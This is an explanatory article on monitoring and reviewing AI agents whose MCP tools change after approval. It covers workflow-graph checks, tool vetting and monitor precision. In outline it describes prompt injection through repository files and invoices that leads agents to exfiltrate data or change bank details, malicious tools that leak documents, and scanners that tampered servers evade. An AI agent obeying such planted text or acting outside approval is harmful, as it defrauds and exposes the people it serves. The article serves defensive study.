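# Design review and runtime monitoring for AI agents whose tools change daily

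## What changes in a deployed agent, and when it can be checked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and calls tools to carry out a task. A tool is a function outside the model that does one job, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or sending a payment. Granados (2026) points out in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* that a model without tools can only suggest steps, and the user then has to open the calendar, create the ticket and send the email by hand. An agent takes those steps itself. In joint guidance of May 2026, summarised by the legal news site Mondaq, cybersecurity authorities from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom similarly defined agentic AI as systems that combine language models with external tools so that they can reason, plan and act autonomously.

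An organisation can check an agent before deployment and while it runs. A design review analyses the agent's workflow, tools and permissions before deployment, without running the agent on live tasks. A runtime monitor checks the agent's actions against a policy as they happen, and enforces the policy if it can also block them. Agents rarely stay the same, unlike a fixed program, for which a careful review might be most of the checking needed. An agent's tools often belong to other companies, which can add, rewrite or withdraw them on any working day, and its model can change too.

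The example throughout is an invented company whose back-office agents use 50 tool servers (services that offer tools to agents) and make 20,000 tool calls a day. One agent reads invoices from email, looks up each supplier, asks a manager for approval and pays. The company's security team reviewed and approved this agent on Monday. The company changed nothing after that, but on Tuesday the vendor that runs the supplier server added a tool that edits suppliers' bank details.

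### One tool call, from proposal to effect

Agents commonly reach tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Its main software libraries were downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's July 2026 release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, distinguishes three roles. The host is the application that contains the model. Each client is a component inside the host that manages the connection to one server, and the server offers the tools.

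The model receives a definition of each tool. In the Model Context Protocol specification's chapter *Tools* (2026), a definition has a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of the parameters the tool accepts. A server may add annotations about how the tool behaves, but clients must treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

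Suppose the invoice agent has just read a bill from a firm called Northfield Paper and needs that firm's record. The client has already fetched the tool definitions from the supplier server with a `tools/list` request, and the host has added them to the text the model reads, next to the task and the invoice. The model now proposes calling `find_supplier` with the argument "Northfield Paper". This proposal has no effect outside the model until the client sends it to the server as a `tools/call` request. The server then runs its own code, using whatever access it has to the supplier database, and returns a result. The host adds that result to the model's text, and the model proposes the next step.

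The model chooses a tool based on a free-text description, without seeing the server's code. Shen and colleagues stress that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not validate this description. Microsoft noted in an April 2026 post that MCP also has no built-in point, between the model's proposed call and the request, at which a policy decides whether this agent may call this tool with these arguments at this time. The MCP specification recommends but does not require that a human be able to refuse a call, so a company that wants a firm barrier has to build or buy one.

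### How a server announces a change

The same specification allows a server's set of tools to change over time and to vary with the caller's authorisation. A reviewer who connects with a restricted test account may therefore see fewer tools than the live agent will.

A client can learn of a change by requesting the tool list again. Since the July 2026 revision, every tool list carries a freshness time, which the change log, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes as a hint that lets clients reuse a stored copy and ask less often. The specification's example sets it to five minutes. The server may still change its tools before the time runs out.

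Alternatively, the server can notify the client of changes. Under Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), the client opens a long-lived stream and specifies which kinds of change it wants to hear about, and the server must not send notices of any other kind. A server that supports these notices "should" send one when its list of available tools changes. The wording leaves unclear whether a new description for an existing tool name counts as a change to the list.

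The notice contains only a type and a subscription number. It does not identify which tool changed or how, so the client has to fetch the list again and compare it with the old one. The manual for the official Python library, Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions*, describes several ways a client can miss a notice. The server does not store notices for a client whose connection has dropped. If several copies of a server run behind a load balancer without a shared message channel, notice of a change on one copy never reaches a client listening to another, and no error appears. A developer can also switch the notices off. The manual's sample server has a tool called `enable_reports` that registers another tool on the running server when an agent calls it, so an agent's own action can add to the tools available.

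Even a notice that arrives goes to client software. Whether any person at the company hears of it depends on the host.

### What can change after approval

The reviewed baseline is the configuration that the last review approved, and configuration drift is any difference between that baseline and the running configuration. Drift can occur in at least eight parts of the system, most of which the owner does not fully control.

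| What changes | Who can change it | Does the agent's owner hear of it? |
|---|---|---|
| The set of tools | The server's operator | If the client subscribes or compares lists, and the host passes it on |
| Descriptions and schemas | The server's operator | As above, with less certainty |
| The code behind a tool | The operator, and authors of libraries it uses | No: MCP has no notice for this |
| The network endpoint | Whoever controls the server's registry entry | No |
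| Permissions | Administrators, and users who consent to wider access | The person who consents knows; the reviewer may not |
| The workflow | The owner's own developers | Yes, though the reviewer may not |
| The model | The model provider or cloud platform | Often, depending on the deployment's settings |
| The data the agent reads | Anyone who can write to a source | No |

When a change to a tool or its definition can be checked depends heavily on the platform that hosts the agent. In ChatGPT workspaces, an administrator's approval freezes a snapshot of the server's tools and inputs, according to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*. Later changes don't take effect until an administrator refreshes the list. New actions then start out disabled, and edits to existing ones appear as a comparison of old and new. But OpenAI does not proactively notify administrators that a server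 needs review, so a failing call may be the first sign of a change. Boomi's *Managing MCP tools* describes a similar hold on its integration platform. When a tool changes, the console marks it as stale, and agents lose access to it until someone reviews and saves the new version.

In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, by contrast, every tool that a connected server publishes becomes available automatically, and later updates and removals also take effect automatically. Microsoft's *Add tools and resources from a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server* explains that an administrator can stop new tools from becoming available this way by turning off the "Allow all" setting, which is on by default. Whether the invoice agent gains the power to edit bank details on Tuesday may therefore depend on a default setting that nobody considered on Monday.

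Automatic screening falls between these designs. For agents in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft is introducing a mode that fetches tool definitions from the server in each session, compares them with the last known set, and runs classifiers over every new or modified tool before activating it. This is meant to get new tools to users in near real time, whereas republishing the agent took days to weeks. Administrators see a banner on the agent's details page but cannot turn off the mode separately; they can only restrict or block the whole agent. The classifiers look for harmful content and for hidden instructions aimed at the model. The supplier server's new tool would presumably pass, because it is a legitimate feature and accurately described. It is dangerous only when used by an agent that also reads strangers' emails and pays invoices, and a check of the tool alone cannot take that into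 account.

Freezing a tool's definition does not prevent changes to the code behind it. A server can keep the name, description and schema of `find_supplier` and run different code when the tool is called. The public MCP registry, where developers list their servers, can't be used to detect this. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 72,606 version records in the registry and found no tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them. It also found that 4.2% of servers with more than one version had moved their network endpoint to a different host under the same registry name. In Kraishan's view, most of these moves were surely routine migrations, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

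Permissions tend to widen in small steps. The November 2025 revision of the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2025) added incremental consent, which lets an agent start with narrow access and request more when a task calls for it. Each grant may be sensible on its own, but the reviewer approved only the access that existed at the time of review. A wider grant may also bring new tools, since the tool list can depend on authorisation.

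Ordinarily, changes to the model come with more warning than changes to any other part of the agent. Microsoft's Foundry cloud service lets customers choose, for each deployment, whether to upgrade when the default version changes, upgrade only when the current version expires, or refuse automatic upgrades. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before changing an Azure OpenAI model's default version, and warns that the model's behaviour may change too. Refusing upgrades only postpones the change, because the deployment stops working when the provider retires the model.

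Foundry also has a router that picks a model for each request, and changes there can be much harder to notice. InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the router's pool gained Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 family and lost four older models. Customers on the default configuration received the new pool with no redeployment and no version number to identify the change. Those who had chosen their own subset of models did not receive the additions. Christos Panagiotidis, an engineer quoted by InfoQ, warned that a new model in the pool can change how an application selects tools even though the format of its responses stays the same. Each response names the model that produced it, so an owner who keeps the logs can at least trace afterwards which model handled each request.

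The data is also new on every run. Shen and colleagues describe an early 2025 attack in which outsiders placed malicious files in public GitHub repositories. A developer's AI assistant read one of these files during ordinary work, and the text led it to send data out of private repositories using a second tool. The attackers did not need to alter any tool, permission or model. The invoice agent is exposed in the same way, because outsiders write the invoices.

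### What each check has in front of it

A design reviewer works from a model of the system, typically a workflow graph whose nodes are the agent's steps and whose edges are the permitted transitions between them. For the invoice agent, the nodes are reading, lookup, approval and payment. The reviewer can check whether any route through the graph reaches payment without passing through approval, and the check covers a branch that runs once a year as well as one that runs every hour. But the reviewer has no live data. A review done on Monday may be entirely correct about Monday's system, but it can't examine Tuesday's invoices, and its graph has no node for editing bank details because the server has no such tool at that point.

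A runtime monitor, by contrast, checks the calls an agent proposes during a single run. Suppose an emailed invoice includes a notice that Northfield Paper has changed banks, and the agent proposes a call to `edit_bank_details` with the account number from the email. The monitor can check the real tool name and arguments, and can stop the call. But if another branch allows payment without approval, the monitor has no evidence of it until a run takes that branch.

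What the monitor catches also depends on its policy. A rule that permits only Monday's tools would block the edit, but a rule that caps payment size would let it through. The payment that follows would then look normal, with a plausible amount, a manager's approval, and an account number that matches the supplier database because the agent has just changed the database. To catch the fraud at that point, a monitor has to connect the payment with the earlier edit. The open-source policy layer that Microsoft described in April 2026 could not yet do this because it evaluated each call separately. Taint tracking, which labels data by origin and checks the labels where the data is used, is one way to record that the account number came from a stranger's email.

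### Counting alarms and misses

Each check can miss real problems and raise false alarms. Comparing them requires three measures, which are easiest to define using counts. The figures below are invented and cover one day of the company's tool calls, 20 of which were harmful.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful calls | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless calls | 222 | 19,758 | 19,980 |
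| Total | 240 | 19,760 | 20,000 |

Coverage, also called recall, is the share of real faults or attacks that the check detects, which for this monitor on this day was 18 of 20, or 90%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 18 of 240, or 7.5%. The benign firing rate is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, here 222 of 19,980 calls, or 1.1%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 90% and the 1.1%, while the staff who answer the alarms would find that more than nine in ten were false.

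The benign firing rate means little without its unit. Suppose each agent run makes ten calls, so there are 2,000 runs in the day, and the 20 harmful calls occur in 20 separate runs. If each of the 222 false alarms occurs in a different harmless run, the monitor flags 222 of the 1,980 harmless runs, or 11%. For a design review, the natural unit is perhaps the tool or workflow, so the rate would be the share of harmless ones that the reviewer flags.

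Precision is also much easier to measure than coverage, since someone has to examine only the alarms. Kraishan measured the precision of a scanner that searches the source code of MCP servers for known weaknesses. Of 294 findings checked by hand, 165 were real, a precision of 56%, which ranged from 17% for one kind of weakness to 93% for another. Measuring coverage requires knowing what the check missed. Kraishan inspected 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing and found a real problem in 2 of them, but could not give a recall figure for all servers because the total number of problems is unknown.

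## Reviewing the workflow before deployment

A design review starts from the agent's source code and ends with a record of exactly what the reviewer approved. In between, the reviewer should:

1. extract the workflow graph from the code;
2. label each step with its kind, its tools and the way it handles data;
3. check the structure for steps that can never run and runs that can never end;
4. check rules about the order of actions, such as approval before payment;
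5. follow data from sources that outsiders can write to, as far as the actions that matter;
6. record the result as the reviewed baseline.

Researchers published tools for most of these steps in 2026. Scanning the code inside each of the agent's tools is a separate job.

### Extracting the graph and labelling its steps

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a code library for connecting model calls, tools and human decisions. Frameworks describe workflows in very different ways. A LangGraph developer registers each step with `add_node` and joins steps with `add_edge`, so the graph is explicit. A CrewAI developer writes a list of tasks, and their order depends on whether a setting makes the process sequential or hierarchical. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, built a tool that reads workflows from these two frameworks, AutoGen and Google's Agent Development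 Kit, and converts them all into the same kind of graph:

`G = (V, E, κV, κE, T, v0, Vf)`

V is the set of steps, and E is the set of permitted transitions between them. The function κV gives each step a kind, such as entry, exit, tool, model call, human or router (a step that chooses a branch), and κE marks each transition as direct, conditional, parallel or loop. T lists the tools that each tool step may call, v0 is the single entry, and Vf is the set of exits.

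Suppose the version of the invoice agent that arrived for Monday's review had a shortcut for urgent invoices. Its graph has seven steps and eight transitions:

| Step | Kind | Tool | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | entry | | read |
| read | tool | `read_email` | lookup |
| lookup | tool | `find_supplier` | route |
| route | router | | approval if normal, payment if urgent |
| approval | human | | payment if approved, end if refused |
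| payment | tool | `send_payment` | end |
| end | exit | | |

The reviewer should read the labels before relying on any check that uses them. In LangGraph workflows, Agentproof labels a step as human if its name contains "human". It would therefore label the approval step above as a model call and report that nobody approves payments. It would also label a formatting step called `prepare_for_human` as human, which could hide the lack of a real human step. Xavier and colleagues list more reliable methods, such as asking developers to mark human steps explicitly. Apart from these labels, their extractors recovered every step and transition in 27 test cases, but those cases used small stand-ins for framework objects, which are tidier than real projects.

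### Checking the structure

Agentproof runs six checks on the graph:

| Check | The graph passes if |
|---|---|
| Exits reachable | a path leads from the entry to every exit |
| No traps | every step that a run can reach has a path to some exit |
| No dead ends | every step other than an exit has a next step |
| Router shape | every transition out of a router is conditional |
| Human present | at least one step is human |
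| Tools declared | every tool step names its tools |

These checks need only standard graph searches, and running them on a synthetic graph of 5,000 steps took about a tenth of a second. When a check fails, the tool prints a witness path, a route through the graph that demonstrates the fault. In one test workflow, which sorts incoming email, the developer had added a drafting step for normal-priority messages without connecting it to the sending step. The witness path ran from the start through the classifier, the router and the normal-priority handler to the drafting step, where it stopped. In use, normal-priority emails would have gone unanswered without any error message.

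The invoice graph passes all six checks. The fifth requires only that the graph contain a human step, and it does, although urgent invoices never reach that step. An optional, stricter version of the check can find this shortcut. The reviewer names the sensitive tools, in this case `send_payment`. The program then deletes every human step, along with the transitions into and out of it, and searches the remaining graph from the start. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, a run can call that tool without a human being involved.

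With the approval step gone, the search visits start, read, lookup and route. The normal branch now leads nowhere, but the urgent branch still leads to payment. The check fails with this witness path:

start → read → lookup → route → payment

If the developers remove the urgent branch and run the check again, the search stops at route and does not reach payment. Every path to payment in the full graph must therefore go through approval.

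This result covers every path in the graph, but it establishes only that a run visits the approval step, not that the manager agreed. If a developer accidentally swapped the "approved" and "refused" conditions, the graph would keep the same shape and still pass.

The search can also raise false alarms because it assumes that a run could take any branch, regardless of the branch's conditions. For example, the check would flag the urgent branch even if it were open only to suppliers whose standing payments a manager had already approved. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often branches that no real run could take cause false alarms.

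The researchers tried the six checks on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 steps each. Five had structural defects and ten had no human step. The researchers wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included known bad patterns, so these counts don't show how common such faults are in deployed agents. A missing human step isn't always a fault, since some of the ten workflows did low-risk work that arguably needed no approval.

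### Checking the order of actions

Deleting the human steps tests only whether some approval comes before the first payment. Suppose the developers fix the shortcut and then add a transition from the payment step back to itself, for emails that contain several invoices. The workflow still can't reach payment once the approval step is deleted, so the check passes, even though the agent could now pay ten invoices after a manager approves only one.

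The rule the company wants is that each payment needs its own approval. A reviewer can express this as a finite automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a few states and changes state when certain events occur:

| Current state | After an approval | After a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Approved | Violation |
| Approved | Approved | Waiting |
| Violation | Violation | Violation |

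The program checks the rule without running the agent by searching over pairs of a step in the graph and the automaton's state after that step. The search begins at (start, Waiting) and stays in Waiting through read, lookup and route. In the original graph, the normal branch then leads to (approval, Approved) and on to (payment, Waiting) without violating the rule. The urgent branch leads straight from (route, Waiting) to (payment, Violation), so the program reports the violation and traces the path back. In the version that can repeat payments, the search also finds the second, unapproved payment when it goes from (payment, Waiting) to (payment, Violation). The number of pairs is at most the number of steps times the number of states, here 7 × 3 = 21, so the search stays fast.

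Agentproof has its own language for such rules and turns them into automata. The language can forbid an event or require that one event follow another, possibly within a set number of steps. It can't directly require that one event come before another, such as approval before payment. One rule in the paper, meant to ensure that software releases are approved, requires an approval after each deployment, so a team that deploys first and approves afterwards satisfies it. As the paper defines the automaton, even a single deployment that nobody ever approves passes, because a violation occurs only when a second deployment comes before the approval. For rules like the company's, a reviewer has to use the deletion check or build the automaton by hand.

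Xavier and colleagues wrote 15 rules and could express all of them in their language. As they acknowledge, this is weak evidence that the language is sufficient, since they designed both. Their comparison with testing is more informative. They simulated ten random runs of each workflow and also searched the combined graph. For the two most common kinds of rule, the search found every violation that the simulations found, plus one in a workflow where all ten runs had missed the faulty path.

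### Faults that the graph's shape does not show

Many faults leave the graph looking normal. In *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 861 issue reports from 13 agent frameworks and identified 783 as workflow bugs, meaning faults in how developers connected the steps. About a quarter of these bugs were visible in the graph's structure, while the rest depended on how a step or a piece of shared data behaves.

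Suppose the invoice agent checks for duplicate invoices and blocked suppliers at the same time, and both steps write to a shared field called `warnings`. Frameworks use a merge rule, or reducer, to handle multiple writes to the same field. If the rule adds each result to a list, the manager sees both warnings, but if it keeps only the latest value, one is lost. The steps and transitions are the same in both cases, so checking the graph's shape cannot distinguish them.

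Chen and colleagues' analyser, APSIS, therefore adds this information to the graph. It translates code from six frameworks into a common intermediate representation:

`W = (V, E, Σ, κ, λ)`

V, E and κ again describe steps, transitions and kinds. Σ is the set of shared fields, each with its merge rule. The labels in λ record facts about behaviour, such as whether an input is mandatory and what a step's role is. Each workflow also records how its framework schedules steps, because steps connected in the same way can behave differently in different frameworks.

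APSIS then searches for twelve patterns in six categories. The pattern for the lost warning, a typical one, matches when a field keeps only the latest value, two steps write to it, and the graph has no path from either step to the other, so they may run at the same time. The examples below are invented for the invoice agent.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled and runaway workflows | A step can never start, or a loop can never end | Payment waits for a currency that no step supplies |
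| Broken data handoffs | A step sends data that the next one cannot accept | Lookup returns a list, but approval expects one supplier |
| Misrouted dispatch | A router names a missing step, or a branch leads nowhere | The router returns "approve", but the step is called "approval" |
| Corrupted shared state | Steps overwrite each other's data or read it too early | One of two warnings disappears |
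| Unwired subflows | A nested workflow lacks an input it needs | A bank-check workflow never receives the account number |
| Role and interrupt violations | A coordinator has tools it should not have, or a pause for a human comes at the wrong point | The manager gets the approval request before the agent has read the invoice |

The researchers tested APSIS on 135 workflows with reproducible bugs and on a corrected version of each, which the framework's maintainers had accepted. APSIS flagged 84% of the faulty workflows and 8% of the corrected ones, for a precision of 91%. It took a median of 0.7 seconds per workflow. The validators built into the frameworks accepted all 135 faulty workflows. Three language models that read the same code caught 77% to 88% of the faults but also flagged 49% to 67% of the corrected workflows.

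The 91% precision would be lower in most companies, because the test was designed so that half of its workflows had bugs. If only one workflow in ten had a bug, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 54%.

In an experiment, removing the patterns that depend on behaviour labels cut APSIS's coverage from 84% to 50%, a loss of 46 bugs. The remaining patterns used data types, step names and the graph's shape. A simpler analyser that looked only at the shape found 17% of the bugs.

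Chen and colleagues also ran APSIS on more than 40 actively maintained open-source projects and found 36 previously unknown bugs. Maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. One bug, in an example workflow that NVIDIA ships with its agent toolkit, was a lost-update fault much like the missing warning. It would have appeared only with batches large enough for parallel steps to finish together. In another project, the agent returned its final revision without sending it to the reviewer, which is essentially the same fault as in the invoice agent's urgent branch.

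### The loop that cost $47,000

Chen and colleagues use a well-known incident to explain runaway workflows. A research step passes its work to an analysis step, which passes it to a verification step, which always sends it back to analysis. No transition leads from this cycle to the end of the workflow. LangGraph compiles the code without an error, and each step looks sensible when read alone. APSIS finds the fault by looking for groups of steps in which every step can reach every other, then checking whether each group has a suitable way out. Analysis and verification form a group with no suitable way out.

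The incident is less well documented than the analysis. Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, gives a second-hand account of four agents, two of which exchanged requests for clarification for 11 days before anyone noticed. The system had no limit on steps or spending. Anhaia lists weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which add up to $25,658 rather than $47,000. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) identifies the company as GetOnStack, which later developed a platform for deploying agents and so had some commercial interest in the story. Anhaia describes the agents messaging one another with nothing coordinating them, so the LangGraph program is probably a reconstruction. A reviewer of the original system would have seen the loop only by treating "ask another agent" as a transition.

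Agentproof's check for traps would also catch a loop with no exit. More often, the loop has an exit, but the model's output determines when the agent takes it. Suppose the invoice agent repeats the supplier lookup until the model labels the record a match for the invoice. The graph has a path to the end, so it passes the check, but a badly scanned invoice could keep the agent searching indefinitely.

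Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built an analyser that doesn't count such an exit as a limit. It looks for loops that repeatedly call a model or tool, or keep adding to stored data, and checks whether a firm limit, such as a maximum number of turns, applies to the whole loop. A limit of ten turns on an inner agent doesn't stop an outer loop that keeps restarting it. In 6,549 open-source agent repositories, the analyser reported 74 unlimited loops, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand. That precision depended on a language model, which filtered an initial list of 340 candidates. A team that wanted to avoid the extra model calls could have found the same 68 loops by reading all 340 candidates, about five for each real fault.

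### Following data to consequential actions

Even if a manager approves every payment, the account number may have come from a stranger's email, so the reviewer also needs to know which parts of the workflow text from outsiders can reach.

Ordinary program analysis follows data from one function call to the next, but agent frameworks create connections that don't look like function calls. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research agent that can search the web and hand work to an operations agent, which can send email. No line of code passes a search result to the email tool. The two tools are connected because the developer listed the operations agent as a possible recipient of the research agent's work, and because the agents share a memory.

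AgentFlow represents such connections in a dependency graph whose nodes are agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and control policies such as approval requirements. Component edges record which prompt, model and tools belong to which agent, control edges record which tool or agent can run next, and data edges record where information can travel. To find risky tools, AgentFlow searches for cases where prompt text can reach an agent, the agent can call a sensitive tool, and the agent's data can enter that tool's arguments.

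The search reported risks in 238 of 5,399 open-source agent programs. Wang and colleagues inspected 100 reports by hand and judged 73 to be real vulnerabilities. In 25 of the other 27, data could flow as reported, but the tool that received it was fairly harmless, for example because it could only read from a database. They also inspected 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report, and found nine missed risks. Some of these agents attached their tools while running, so the source code contained nothing for the analyser to follow.

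AgentFlow's published search starts from prompts, but the invoice agent receives an invoice as the result of `read_email`, so the reviewer would have to start the search there. The same method should work, because the graph includes edges from tool results back to the agent. It would show that text from the email can reach `send_payment`. The agent needs that path to get the amount from the invoice, so the reviewer mainly needs to know whether anything checks the data on the way.

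AgentSecGraph, the tool that accompanies *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026), starts from each sensitive operation in the code, such as running a command or writing a file. It works backwards to find where the operation's inputs come from and whether the code contains safeguards, such as a list of permitted values. Cui illustrates the need for this with three tools that all run system commands. The first runs whatever the agent supplies, the second replaces the agent's input with a fixed command, and the third accepts input only from a permitted list. A scanner that only searched for commands would treat all three alike.

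AgentSecGraph found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 repositories. It could trace an input to 41% of them and found a possible safeguard for 13%. These figures cover only what the analysis could detect, so an operation with no detected safeguard isn't necessarily vulnerable. When Cui reproduced 22 behaviours in controlled tests, only one was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and 20 had adequate protection under the conditions tested. For calls to external tools, where this company most needs the analysis, it traced an input in only 11% of cases and found a possible safeguard in about 1%.

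Data can also leak outwards. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, describe a user who asks an agent to email a payment date to an auditor. The agent reads the whole transaction file and sends the card number and security code as well. They define over-exposed data as whatever the agent retrieved and sent on, but the user did not mean to share and the task did not require:

`over-exposed = (sent − (needed ∪ intended)) ∩ retrieved`

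Lin and colleagues argue that static code analysis would probably fail here, because the model decides at runtime which tools to call and what to pass between them. AgentRaft therefore combines analysis with test runs. It draws a graph of every plausible way for one tool's output to become another's input, using data types to discard impossible pairs and a language model to check the rest. For each path, it then writes a prompt intended to make the agent follow that path, runs the agent and records what data moves. Several language models then vote on whether the agent sent more than it should have.

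In a test environment based on 6,675 real tools, 57% of the possible tool chains exposed too much data. That figure is a share of tool combinations, tested with prompts designed to trigger them, so it doesn't measure how often agents leak data in ordinary use. In *ChainFuzzer*, some of the same researchers (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 365 security vulnerabilities in 20 agent applications, of which 302 needed more than one tool.

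The disagreement over static analysis is partly about what a reviewer wants to know. Without running the agent, AgentFlow can show that data might travel from one tool to another, whereas AgentRaft can show that it did. However, a test result covers only the prompts tried and the model the agent was using that day. A sensible approach would be to map the possible flows first, then test the ones that end in a payment, an outgoing message or a change to records.

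### Recording the reviewed baseline

The review is only useful later if people can tell what it covered. A good starting point is a bill of materials, which lists the agent's components and the connections between them. AgentFlow can generate one from source code. It succeeded on 98 of 100 sampled projects, listing 2,295 components and 1,008 connections. Three existing tools recorded far fewer connections. Without the connections, a reader can see that a payment tool exists but not which agent can use it.

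A list generated from source code isn't enough for agents that use tool servers, because the code may contain only a server's address. The reviewer has to add the tool names, descriptions and schemas that the server offered on the day of the review. The baseline should also include the exact version of the code and framework, the workflow graph with its corrected labels, the list of sensitive tools and the rules about order. The framework's version matters because, as Chen and colleagues observe, frameworks can execute the same workflow differently from one release to the next.

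Two further lists are easy to leave out: the alarms that the reviewer accepted, with the reasons for accepting them, and the transitions that the software could not determine from the code. The first saves the next reviewer from investigating the same alarms again. APSIS assumes that undetermined transitions are unsafe, but another tool may omit them, which makes the graph look more complete than it is.

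### Agents without a fixed graph

The structural checks need a useful graph, and many agents don't have one. Their developers give the model a goal and a list of tools and let it plan freely. An accurate graph of such an agent has a model step in the middle, with transitions to and from every tool. Deleting the human steps still leaves a direct transition from the model to payment. The check therefore fails for every sensitive tool, regardless of what the agent would do. Instructing the model in the prompt to ask a manager first doesn't change this result, because it makes the direct route less likely without removing it.

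A reviewer can still examine these agents' tool lists, permissions and possible data flows. The company can also take some decisions away from the model. If the agent's only payment tool is a small fixed workflow that gets a manager's approval and then pays, the reviewer can check that workflow properly and leave the rest of the planning to the agent.

Even if an agent starts with a fixed graph, some frameworks let a program add agents or change transitions during a run. Xavier and colleagues note that the earlier guarantee may not hold after such a change unless someone checks the new graph. Repeating the check takes milliseconds, but the result depends on labels and lists that a person drew up for the old system.

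The invoice agent runs into this problem on Tuesday, when the vendor adds `edit_bank_details` to the supplier server. Suppose the agent's lookup step loads every tool that server offers. The company's code and the graph's steps and transitions stay the same. Only T, the list of tools available at each step, changes. If the security team repeated Monday's check on the updated graph, it would still pass because its list of sensitive tools contains only `send_payment`. Once someone adds `edit_bank_details` to that list, the check fails and prints a path from start through read to lookup, where the agent can now change a supplier's bank account without asking anyone.

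## Vetting a tool before the agent may use it

The security team can add `edit_bank_details` to its list of sensitive tools only after someone has noticed the tool and worked out what it does. Vetting a tool means gathering evidence about it, then admitting it, admitting it with restrictions or rejecting it. A company whose agents use 50 tool servers will make this decision far more often than it redesigns a workflow, so it can't investigate fully every time.

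### Four levels of evidence

Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, sort the evidence into four levels, each of which takes more work to obtain than the one before:

| Level | What the reviewer needs | What it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | The tool's entry in the tool list and its documentation | What the provider says the tool does | Anything the provider left out |
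| System calls | A copy of the tool that runs, and a tracer | Files opened, network connections made, programs started | The purpose of each action |
| Observed effects | Realistic inputs, and stand-ins for outside services | Requests sent, kinds of data read, records changed | Behaviour that the test inputs don't trigger |
| Source code | Readable code and an analyser | Hidden or conditional behaviour | Whether the code would ever run |

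One malicious tool in the study converts PDF files to text and secretly sends their contents elsewhere. Its description mentions only the conversion. A trace of its system calls (requests to the operating system, for example to open a file) would show a network connection, but that might be a harmless licence check. In a mock run, the reviewer's stand-in server would receive the request and show that it contained the document's text. If the tool sent only documents containing the word "confidential", a test with an ordinary document would not trigger the leak, but the source code would show the condition.

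ToolGuardian turns such findings into short facts and applies written rules to them. One sample rule rejects any tool that can both run shell commands and use the network. The system also records mismatches between a tool's description and its observed effects. A mismatch doesn't prove malice, because documentation often falls out of date, as *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) notes.

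The middle two levels require a tool that starts, which can be an obstacle. In *My Credentials, Please* (2026), a study of 7,222 open-source servers, 86% of those written in Python started, but only 12% of those in Rust did. Ravindran and Deochake found that running the rules took almost no effort. Most of the effort went into writing them, defining exceptions and checking the results.

### How much descriptions and system calls reveal

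In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a Cisco scanner that searches tool descriptions and schemas for suspicious phrases. It flagged 15.9% of 731 sessions in which a tampered server carried out an attack, and 16.3% of 1,140 other sessions. The second figure is not purely a false-alarm rate, because some of those sessions involved a tampered server whose attack had not gone off. Of the 82 tampered versions, 52 left the tool list unchanged, so no scanner that reads only descriptions could have caught them.

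System calls contain far more evidence, but it needs interpreting. The default rules of Falco, a widely used monitor for Linux servers, fired on every session, harmful or not, because they treat starting a shell or reading certain system files as suspicious, and the agent did both in ordinary work. A small language model trained on system-call traces caught 98% of the attacks and fired on 2.6% of harmless sessions.

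That model had seen the same types of attack in training. King and colleagues also trained models on some families of attack and tested them on others. These models scored an attack session higher than a harmless one 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That fell to 76% when the researchers hid most network addresses and temporary file names, so the original model had probably learned partly to recognise details of the test attacks.

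### What the 16-tool test found

Ravindran and Deochake tested ToolGuardian on eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones. The malicious tools were altered versions of real open-source tools that kept their original functions and descriptions. The rule-based version of the system gave these results:

| Evidence up to and including | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected | Accuracy | F1 |
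|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 50% | 0.56 |
| System calls | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 81% | 0.77 |
| Observed effects | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 88% | 0.86 |
| Source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 81% | 0.82 |

F1 combines precision and coverage into one number:

`F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)`

At the third level, all six rejections were correct, so precision was 100%. Coverage was 75%, which gives an F1 of 0.86.

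The 88% accuracy overstates how useful the system would be in practice, because it counts a harmless tool as correctly handled even if the system admits it only with restrictions. At the third level, the system restricted all eight harmless tools, as well as the two malicious tools it did not reject. A reviewer who saw only the outcome "admit with restrictions" could not have told the harmless tools from the malicious ones.

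Source analysis caught one more malicious tool, but it also led the system to reject two harmless ones. It reveals everything a tool might be able to do, and a legitimate administrative tool can do a lot. One of these was a terminal controller whose code could start programs, execute other code and capture the screen. The analysis identified these abilities correctly, but the rules didn't allow for a tool that needs them. A cruder version of the system, which added up risk scores from the same facts, rejected all eight malicious tools and five of the eight harmless ones.

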